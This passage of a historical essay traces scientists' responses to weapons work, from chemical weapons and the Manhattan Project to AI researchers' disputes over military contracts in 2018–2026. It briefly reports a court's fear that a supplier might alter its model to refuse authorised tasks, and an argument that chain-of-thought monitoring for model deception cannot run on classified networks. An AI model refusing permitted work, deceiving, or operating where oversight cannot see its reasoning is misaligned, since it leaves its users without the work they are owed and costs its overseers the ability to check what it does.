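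Some businesses still opposed ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records an April 1997 hearing on the treaty's "destructive effects" on business, with witnesses from several smaller companies. They were badly outnumbered, since Webber's association represented more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The Federation was campaigning for the treaty, but the large trade associations did support it. The Senate approved the treaty that month by 74 votes to 26.

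*The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy*, a 2007 conference paper, argues that scientists' influence on chemical weapons policy was considerable but declined after the 1980s.

### What the CWC requires

The Geneva Protocol is still in force, and Zanders counts 146 parties in April 2025. It bans only use. The CWC also bans developing, making, keeping and transferring chemical weapons, and gave members ten years to destroy the ones they had. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) records that 130 countries signed it in January 1993, the month it opened for signature. The convention took effect in April 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stocks in 2023.

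The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, as the later League committees had proposed, so it allows chlorine for treating drinking water but bans its use in shells. Because purpose is hard to observe, the treaty also sorts dangerous chemicals into three classes by their toxicity and civilian uses. Companies that handle these chemicals have to report what they make and use, and many must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a new international body. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection.

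As late as 1992 the American negotiators wanted to exempt tear gas entirely. Meselson told the Senate that an exemption would create a market for new battlefield chemicals. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, replied that the limited exceptions of 1975 had done no such harm. The final treaty lets the police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, which is close to what the ACS had asked for in 1973. The treaty mentions herbicides only in its preamble.

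The industry does not want the OPCW's role to grow much further. ICCA, the international association of chemical manufacturers, has questioned how the OPCW's work on general chemical safety relates to the treaty.

### What remains legal, and what the codes say

The CWC allows research for medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and a country may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous poisons for this research. Schummer, who considers all weapons research wrong, objects that a tonne of VX could in theory kill almost a billion people and that at least eighty countries have units doing such research.

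Both numbers are misleading. The first is based on the dose that kills half of a group of rats when injected under the skin. At that dose, a tonne would be enough to inject about 1.2 billion adults individually, half of whom would die. By Schummer's own figure for VX on the skin, it would be enough for about 57 million. The second number counts every country that submitted a declaration for 2015. Only 23 of them declared anything in the most toxic class, and many of the others presumably reported ordinary chemical plants. Even so, a tonne is a generous allowance for testing masks and antidotes.

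Defenders of the exemption usually argue that countries still need protection against anyone who breaks the ban, and that laboratories need real nerve agent to identify it in a sample. The treaty also forbids developing weapons, so a chemist who used the allowance to design one would be breaking it. That answers part of Schummer's objection, but inspectors can measure quantities far more easily than they can judge a chemist's intentions. Defensive researchers also have a reason to look for new poisons, as Boycott's objection of 1920 implied. Some governments have also cheated. Russian chemists probably kept working on a family of nerve agents called Novichok until 1994, a year after Russia signed the CWC.

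Schummer also complains that chemical societies' codes of conduct hardly address weapons research. In 2015, chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the OPCW's help. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit humanity and the environment, know that chemicals can be used as weapons, and prevent and report misuse. The following year, the ACS helped turn the guidelines into a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. Both texts are incompatible with the position the ACS took in 1925.

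The guidelines are voluntary and give little help to a chemist who has been offered a job making small amounts of nerve agent in a defence laboratory. Schummer would tell her to refuse. A supporter of the guidelines could reply that, under a general rule of refusal, the people who develop antidotes and identify the poison after an attack would also be doing wrong. In practice the profession leaves the decision to her, as British scientists left it to each other in 1920. But she could now go to prison for making the same substance as a weapon.

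## Physicists after Hiroshima

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb in Chicago advised the US government not to use it on Japan without warning. No group of chemists is known to have made a similar appeal before the gas attack at Ypres. British scientists first refused gas work in print more than five years after that attack, and the American Chemical Society opposed a ban until 1970. Physicists spoke up much sooner, but most kept working on weapons, as most chemists had.

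### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb, with British help. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in January 1944. He said in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989) that he worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up their own project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

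Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the bomb project on moral grounds. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that colleagues who shared his doubts most often stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

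He wrote this forty years later, so it is only a rough guide to what they thought in 1944. His departure also could not have encouraged anyone else, because security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, whereas Soddy had been able to explain his refusal in Nature. The officers had compiled a dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and they kept him silent even though he easily refuted it. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

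Rotblat moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He was not an absolute pacifist, and admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in the same situation.

### The Franck Report

The Chicago scientists worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, which developed methods for producing plutonium. Its director, Arthur Compton, set up six panels in June 1945 to consider what atomic energy would mean after the war. James Franck, a refugee from Nazi Germany who had tested gas masks for Haber, chaired the panel on social and political questions. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report and later credited Franck and the physicist Leo Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb.

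*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first considered how the United States might protect itself on its own. It argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. A monopoly of uranium was unlikely because the Soviet Union was so large that it probably had some. A bigger stock of bombs would not help much, because an enemy who expected to lose a long arms race would be tempted to strike first. The remaining options were an international agreement or scattering the country's industry and city dwellers across its territory.

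The panel thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If the United Nations and the American public then approved, the United States could still use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum. The panel was advising on how to introduce the weapon, and none of its members offered to stop work.

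They also argued that if there was no hope of an agreement, an arms race was inevitable and the United States should delay it by keeping the bomb hidden for as long as possible. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

That forecast was very good, but a demonstration might not have prevented the race. The historian David Holloway, quoted in von Hippel's *James Franck* (2010), thinks that nothing the United States did could have persuaded Stalin to go without a bomb. The panel also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within days of the second one, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

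Compton and Franck took the report to Washington and left it for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who was out of town. Compton added a note saying that the report gave too little weight to the lives that a quick end to the war would save. On 16 June Compton and three other physicists who advised the government, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported that they could not devise a demonstration likely to end the war.

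### Seventy signatures

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. An early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, and drew 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard softened the text to attract more support and ended with 70 signatures, including his own. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked only that Truman not use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

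Szilard had therefore gained 11 signatures by giving up the flat prohibition. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's online introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945).

About 20 of the signers had job titles in physics, almost as many had titles in chemistry, and several others were biologists. The protest came from one laboratory more than from one discipline, so it is hard to argue that physicists had better consciences than chemists. Signing also carried some risk. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

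Seventy people were still a small minority. Galison and Bernstein (1989) write in *In Any Light* that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and that even after it, few opposed using the bomb on Japan. In their account, the real debate began after Nagasaki.

### The campaign for civilian control

In the autumn of 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's main sites formed local associations, which soon combined into what became the Federation of American Scientists. They first opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department supported. The bill would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy and allowed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The scientists preferred Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which put a civilian commission in charge.

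They used the Franck Report as evidence in this campaign. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report in January 1946. The officer who passed on the request guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had thought about the bomb's political problems before Hiroshima. The army agreed but demanded eight changes, several unrelated to technical secrets. It had also blotted out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, in an original copy. As far as he can make out, the scientists feared that an unannounced attack would make other nations "regard us as a nascent Germany".

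Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946. No group of chemists critical of gas had won as much from a national government. But the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was also responsible for making atomic bombs, so a physicist who had campaigned for civilian control could go on designing weapons for a civilian employer.

The scientists got much less of what they wanted in international policy. In August 1945, Oppenheimer wrote that the nation's safety could rest only on making future wars impossible (*Letter from J.R. Oppenheimer to Henry Stimson*, 1945). In the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a chapter of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that American negotiators stop presenting their plan for international control as take-it-or-leave-it. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

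### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

That Soviet test revived an older proposal to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. Its designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 (the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe), and all eight advised against it.

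The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It objected mainly to the bomb's purpose. It estimated that the damage would cover hundreds of square miles, too large an area for any purely military target. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever make it. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to forgo it only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same.

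The same report recommended making more fissionable material and working harder on battlefield atomic weapons. These advisers considered one bomb intolerable but still supported work on others.

Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported research on it again from 1947. In June 1945, the four physicists advising Stimson failed to devise a demonstration of the atomic bomb. That same month, they put fusion weapons first on their list of research to pursue and suggested a federal budget of a billion dollars a year for the whole atomic field.

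On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb. Some scientists refused to take part, but Edward Teller, the weapon's most consistent supporter, recruited others. The Americans exploded their first large fusion device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955, sooner than the committee's majority had thought likely. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. Soddy had faced no comparable penalty for his refusal.

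Warhead numbers indicate how much weapons work continued. By von Hippel's figures, the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 atomic bombs in early 1956, added more than 5,000 warheads in 1958 alone, and had over 30,000 by the mid-1960s. Research money grew too, though not all at once. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, report that in 1947 the AEC's research director, James Fisk, urged great caution in funding basic research. Schummer puts the military share of the American research budget for science at about two thirds at the height of the Cold War. That figure covers every science, so it is only a rough guide to what physicists received. But the Chemical Warfare Service, which had a small budget, had never received funding on this scale.

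### What Franck and Conant took from gas

Franck and Conant had both worked on gas in the First World War, on opposite sides. Von Hippel, Franck's grandson, suggests that the experience may have made Franck more sensitive to the ethics of the bomb. This is plausible, but it is conjecture, and Franck does not seem to have left a statement confirming it. The best evidence is that when Compton recruited him, Franck set the condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level of government if the United States had one ready first. While serving under Haber, he had seen how little say a junior scientist had once the army possessed a weapon, and he may well have remembered this.

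The Franck Report discusses gas in two places. The United States had large stocks of gas but was not using them, and polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of gassing the Japanese even if it shortened the war. The panel attributed this to "some irrational element in mass psychology", because in its view gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. Franck thus endorsed the factual part of Haber's defence of gas. But he and his colleagues concluded that if the public could reject gas, it might also reject an atomic attack on a city once it understood what that meant. They also thought taxpayers would accept that a government could pay for a weapon and keep it for an extreme emergency.

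The panel also wrote that scientists had in the past been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their "disinterested discoveries". It was too kind to the gas chemists, especially Haber, who had gone to Ypres himself.

Conant worked on the blister agent lewisite as well as mustard gas. In July 1918, as a 25-year-old major, he took over the development of a secret plant near Cleveland to make lewisite. His granddaughter Jennet Conant writes in *The Deadliest Weapon of War That Was Never Actually Used* that he was one of three people there who knew the whole plan from the start. He told the local mayor that the smell came from a new kind of rubber. The plant was about to increase production when the war ended.

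He drew almost no moral lesson from this. In his memoir he still thought gas no worse than shells, and wrote that all war is immoral and that only a complete pacifist had an unassailable position. He was impatient with the objection that gas drifted onto civilians, because by the Second World War bombers were practically aiming at civilians.

This makes his 1949 vote against the hydrogen bomb surprising, since he opposed it largely because it would slaughter civilians. He may have judged weapons by how much they destroyed and cared little about how they did it. A gas shell would then be comparable to an explosive one, while a bomb with no upper limit on its power would belong in a different class. But he also changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In May 1945 he had urged the government to give equal first priority to research on what he called the "super-duper" and to an international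 arms commission. He never gave up on international control. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War* reported that in 1947 he defended the military reasons for bombing Japan and called for an international agency with the power to inspect mines and direct plants.

### Why physicists organised faster

One explanation is that physicists foresaw the harm before anyone used the weapon. They certainly had longer to think than the chemists, since the bomb took years to develop and Haber's chlorine went from proposal to attack in a few months. But foresight alone can't have been enough. In 1924 the League of Nations' experts described what gas might do to cities, and Woker's committee still found few scientists willing to sign an appeal. Los Alamos physicists understood the bomb at least as well as anyone in Chicago, but Galison and Bernstein found that none of them expressed moral doubts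 during the war even about investigating the hydrogen bomb. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its work by the end of 1944, and von Hippel thinks this gave its scientists time to consider what came next. Spare time probably explains better than foresight why the protest came from Chicago.

Another explanation is that the physicists' own side used the weapon. British and American chemists could say that Germany had started gas warfare and that they were only responding. American physicists had no such excuse after Germany's defeat, and the sentence that the army blotted out suggests that this troubled some of them. But Haber's chemists also belonged to the side that struck first, and they did not organise against gas. They were in the middle of a war, which they then lost, and the victors demanded trials. People who feel guilty about what their side did may protest more readily when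 their country has just won.

Physicists also had a near monopoly of expertise. Thousands of industrial chemists could make phosgene, but very few people outside the project understood the bomb in 1945, so congressmen had to listen to those who did. This helps explain why the campaign for the Atomic Energy Act worked. It explains less about why the scientists began to organise, where their own interests deserve more weight than they usually get. The May–Johnson bill threatened the people who would have to work under it. The ACS had a similar concern in 1925, when it feared that a treaty would hamper chemical research. Franck's panel also wanted any system of control to leave peaceful research as free as safety allowed.

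Norman Campbell had hoped in 1920 that a monopoly on expertise would give scientists a say over war, but it gave physicists much less influence once they disagreed with one another. In 1949 the government's most eminent advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman needed only enough physicists to build it, and Teller and Lawrence were eager to help.

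## AI researchers and military use, 2018 to 2026

The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were advising the government that would build it, but most leading AI researchers work for companies. These companies sell the same general-purpose models to hospitals, software firms and armies, so the researchers' disputes about military work have mostly been with their own managers. The two large disputes were in 2018 and 2026, and most of the protesters in both worked at Google.

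### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets, and Google supplied some of the software. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and about a dozen resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that researchers critical of Google also published an open letter warning of "a dangerous alliance" between one country's military and an industry that held personal data from all over the world. Google decided not to renew the contract.

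In June 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It later dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. That July, more than 2,000 people signed a pledge never to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

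Maven continued without Google. Wollman (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, describes it as the Pentagon's main software platform for organising intelligence and data. In February 2025 Google deleted both of its prohibitions, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. The personal pledges remained in place, but nobody could enforce them.

The protest had one lasting effect. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had pulled out in 2018 and might do so again. Alex Turner quotes the report in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), where he describes trying to make Google refuse a second time.

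### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already working for the military when the dispute began. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court record as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

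In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

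"Any lawful use" is a broad demand because American law allows a great deal in both autonomous weapons and surveillance. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define what is appropriate. According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), the government may buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice comes close to mass surveillance.

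Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

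The judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly limits its product is a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor which is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

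Katsas's worry has some basis, because an army that plans operations with a model needs to know that it will still work halfway through. But a customer with that worry can usually buy from another supplier, and the Pentagon soon had plenty of others. The designation went further and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

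Company executives made this refusal, as they did in 1990 when Occidental Chemical would not sell the army an ingredient for nerve gas. The best evidence about individual researchers is a brief that AI professionals at rival firms filed in March in support of Anthropic. They argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed. Dean, a senior Google executive, also signed, although his company stayed silent and, unlike Microsoft, did not file its own brief.

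OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but it announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said he would renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Landymore, in *Open Season*, quotes her as writing that AI has "an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

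### Turner's attempt to stop Google

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, at first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the federal agencies whose officers had shot two people dead during immigration operations in January 2026. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he began trying to keep Google from accepting the same terms.

Turner expected Google to ignore petitions and easily absorb the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers. A few top people were much harder to replace, so his plan depended on Dean, who helped lead the company's Gemini models and had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign the court brief, and had lunch with him in March.

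Turner brought a 25-page proposal for contract terms. The terms would have ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on government contracts and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to the AI staff. Experts in military and surveillance law suggested improvements. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did. Managers kept telling Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal anyway.

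In late April, news broke that Google had signed. The agreement singles out two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise. It describes Google's AI as "not intended for" either of them and adds that customers "should not" use it that way. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that these phrases impose no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the terms also required Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's terms looked somewhat stricter, though OpenAI had published only a small part of them. On 1 May the department named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

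Turner objected on safety as well as moral grounds. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, which is cut off from Google, and he doubted the military had people trained to do it. He admits he is guessing about how the Pentagon runs Gemini.

Turner's account is unusually detailed, and he names the people he asked for help, but it is one participant's version. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the contract contains no binding limits, but Dean could have made the threat and failed to get them. Dean left Google in August, three weeks after Turner published the essay. Turner added a note saying that this honoured the pledge, while conceding that no public information ties the departure to the Pentagon. Another article by Nolan (2026), *How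 stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gives more ordinary reasons for the upheaval at DeepMind that week, when Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive to become chairman.

### Liguori and the other resignations

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she learned more about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that after returning in August 2025, Liguori wrote to her team, asked for a discussion, which a senior manager refused, and posted news articles in internal channels. She says posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule on aggressive language.

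Google says that it does not aim Nimbus at secret or very sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked in 2022 suggest that Israel's defence ministry could use the full range of Google's cloud AI tools, including face detection. Both can be true, because the ministry may be free to use the tools for work that Google did not aim them at.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the April agreement with the Pentagon became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October. Besides weapons, her farewell letter addressed the race to build general-purpose AI, which she no longer believed would benefit society at all. A better Pentagon contract would therefore probably not have kept her.

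René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android phones, had also resigned in June over the Pentagon work. TechRadar reports that he told colleagues Google's management had lost its moral compass. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October because he thought Google had little ability to see how the Pentagon used its AI and no right to veto those uses. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts a BBC report that quotes him, and also mentions unnamed employees who had left or were leaving.

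Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and that it protects employees who raise concerns. It had told staff in a memo after the April deal that it "proudly" works with the US military.

The protesters won one small concession. Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke out anyway. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees.

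### How many people acted

About 600 employees signed an open letter in April 2026 asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of them were AI researchers, and about twenty directors and vice presidents signed openly. About a thousand people had signed by early May. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026.

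DeepMind's size is harder to estimate. Time reported in 2024 that nearly 200 of its staff, about 5 per cent, had signed an earlier letter against military contracts, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. The workforce has probably grown since, so the shares of DeepMind's staff in this table are upper limits.

| Action | People | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition against Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 | 85,000 | nearly 5% |
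| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | about 600 | 190,000 | 0.3% |
| The same letter by early May | about 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Turner's petition to Dean | about 250 | 4,000 | 6% |
| DeepMind signers of the court brief | 18 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Named resignations from DeepMind | 3 | 4,000 | under 0.1% |

(Some of the people who signed Turner's petition worked in Google Research, which makes 6 per cent a little too high even as an upper limit.)

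On these figures, protest across Google was about a tenth as common as in 2018, but this does not measure how much researchers cared. The 2026 letter demanded more, asking Google to reject all classified work, and Turner signed it although he thought that was the wrong place to draw the line. Many employees never heard of the letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also made people more afraid for their jobs.

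Willingness to quit is better evidence, and very few people showed it in either year. Quitting may also change little. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers could fill the vacancies.

### The case for working with the military

Hassabis has defended Google's position by saying that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out over authoritarian ones. Amodei has long made the similar argument that democracies should use AI to stay ahead of autocratic rivals. Anthropic said during the lawsuit that it wanted to help "harness AI for our national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). This preparedness argument is considerably more persuasive to researchers who have Ukraine in mind rather than Gaza.

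Turner replies that even if democracies need military AI, Google could supply it only for uses it approves of, or sign the contract and then lobby Congress for legal limits. Hassabis also distrusts formal oversight boards and prefers to keep a say in decisions. Turner asks what that has achieved, given that the contract contains no binding limits. He concedes that Google's internal process sometimes works, since the company stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But under an "any lawful use" agreement, the company may never learn about the uses it would want to review.

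Anthropic's stand also faces a democratic objection. Voters choose the government and nobody elected Amodei, so it is not obvious why he should decide which lawful operations the army may carry out. But declining to sell something is different from governing, and a citizen can accept that the government decides how to fight and still think that a company may choose what it makes.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a version of the humane-weapon argument. He argues that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and do not need to shoot first to save themselves. He was describing machines that did not yet exist, and he supported a moratorium until they could meet that standard. Like Haldane's case for mustard gas, his argument depends on whether armies would use the new weapon in place of cruder ones or in addition to them.

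### What researchers tell surveys

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The great majority opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to other military uses, especially logistics. The respondents also trusted national militaries much less than scientific organisations to develop AI in the public interest.

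A second survey, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2020, asked 160 AI professionals in American industry how they felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Thirty-eight per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with a humanitarian purpose.

So researchers had a norm against one kind of weapon but not against military work in general. This fits how people acted in 2026 fairly well. Anthropic, Kalinowski and Turner all objected to particular uses, and Liguori's broader rejection was unusual among those who publicly explained their positions. But both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, their samples were small, and the people who chose to answer may have differed from those who did not. The results cannot show what the much larger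 workforce of 2026 thinks.

### Professional societies mostly kept quiet

AI has no single society with the standing that the American Chemical Society (ACS) has in chemistry, but its conferences partly fill that role. The organisers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave a platform to a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons and to the 2018 pledge. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, goes further and rules out papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This sets a norm for acceptable research, though it has little bearing on a general-purpose model that an army adapts later.

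The clearest test of a society came at a conference in Paris on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was about two years old, and its steering committee was chaired by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist best known for campaigning against autonomous weapons. Turner asked Russell to make a statement. Russell told the closing session that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket", and almost everyone in the hall raised a hand for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim director, promised to poll its members.

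The poll never took place and the association issued no statement. According to Turner, Nitzberg gave several reasons, including that Anthropic had already announced it would not give way. Russell had promised to act before the deadline, then two days away, only if time allowed. That is a fair excuse for missing the deadline, but the lawsuit went on for months, which left time to act later. Turner also approached Yoshua Bengio, another eminent researcher, whose office declined without explanation. Five months earlier, Russell, Bengio and Nitzberg had signed a call for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by AI. They evidently found it easier to support a general ban than to criticise the American government during its dispute with one company.

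Human rights and technology groups were more outspoken. In June a coalition called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking targets (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*).

### What is known about AI-assisted targeting

The best-documented case is Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, it marked some 3,700 people wrongly. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender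 a database for cross-checking intelligence. The six consistent accounts are strong evidence that officers relied heavily on the system, but they cannot establish how many people died because of its mistakes.

The evidence from the 2026 war against Iran is thinner. The June coalition cited an NBC investigation which found that Claude and the Maven Smart System were supporting American and Israeli attacks. Critics also point to an American cruise missile that hit a girls' school and killed 168 children and staff, as Common Dreams reports. Nobody has publicly established that an AI system chose the school, and Turner writes that even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what role, if any, Claude played. Because of the secrecy, the engineers who improve a model have no way to learn whether it contributed to a strike like this one.

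Current language models do not steer the weapons. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Gemini is too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried that companies would get used to selling without limits and then apply the same terms to more capable systems.

### The UN talks

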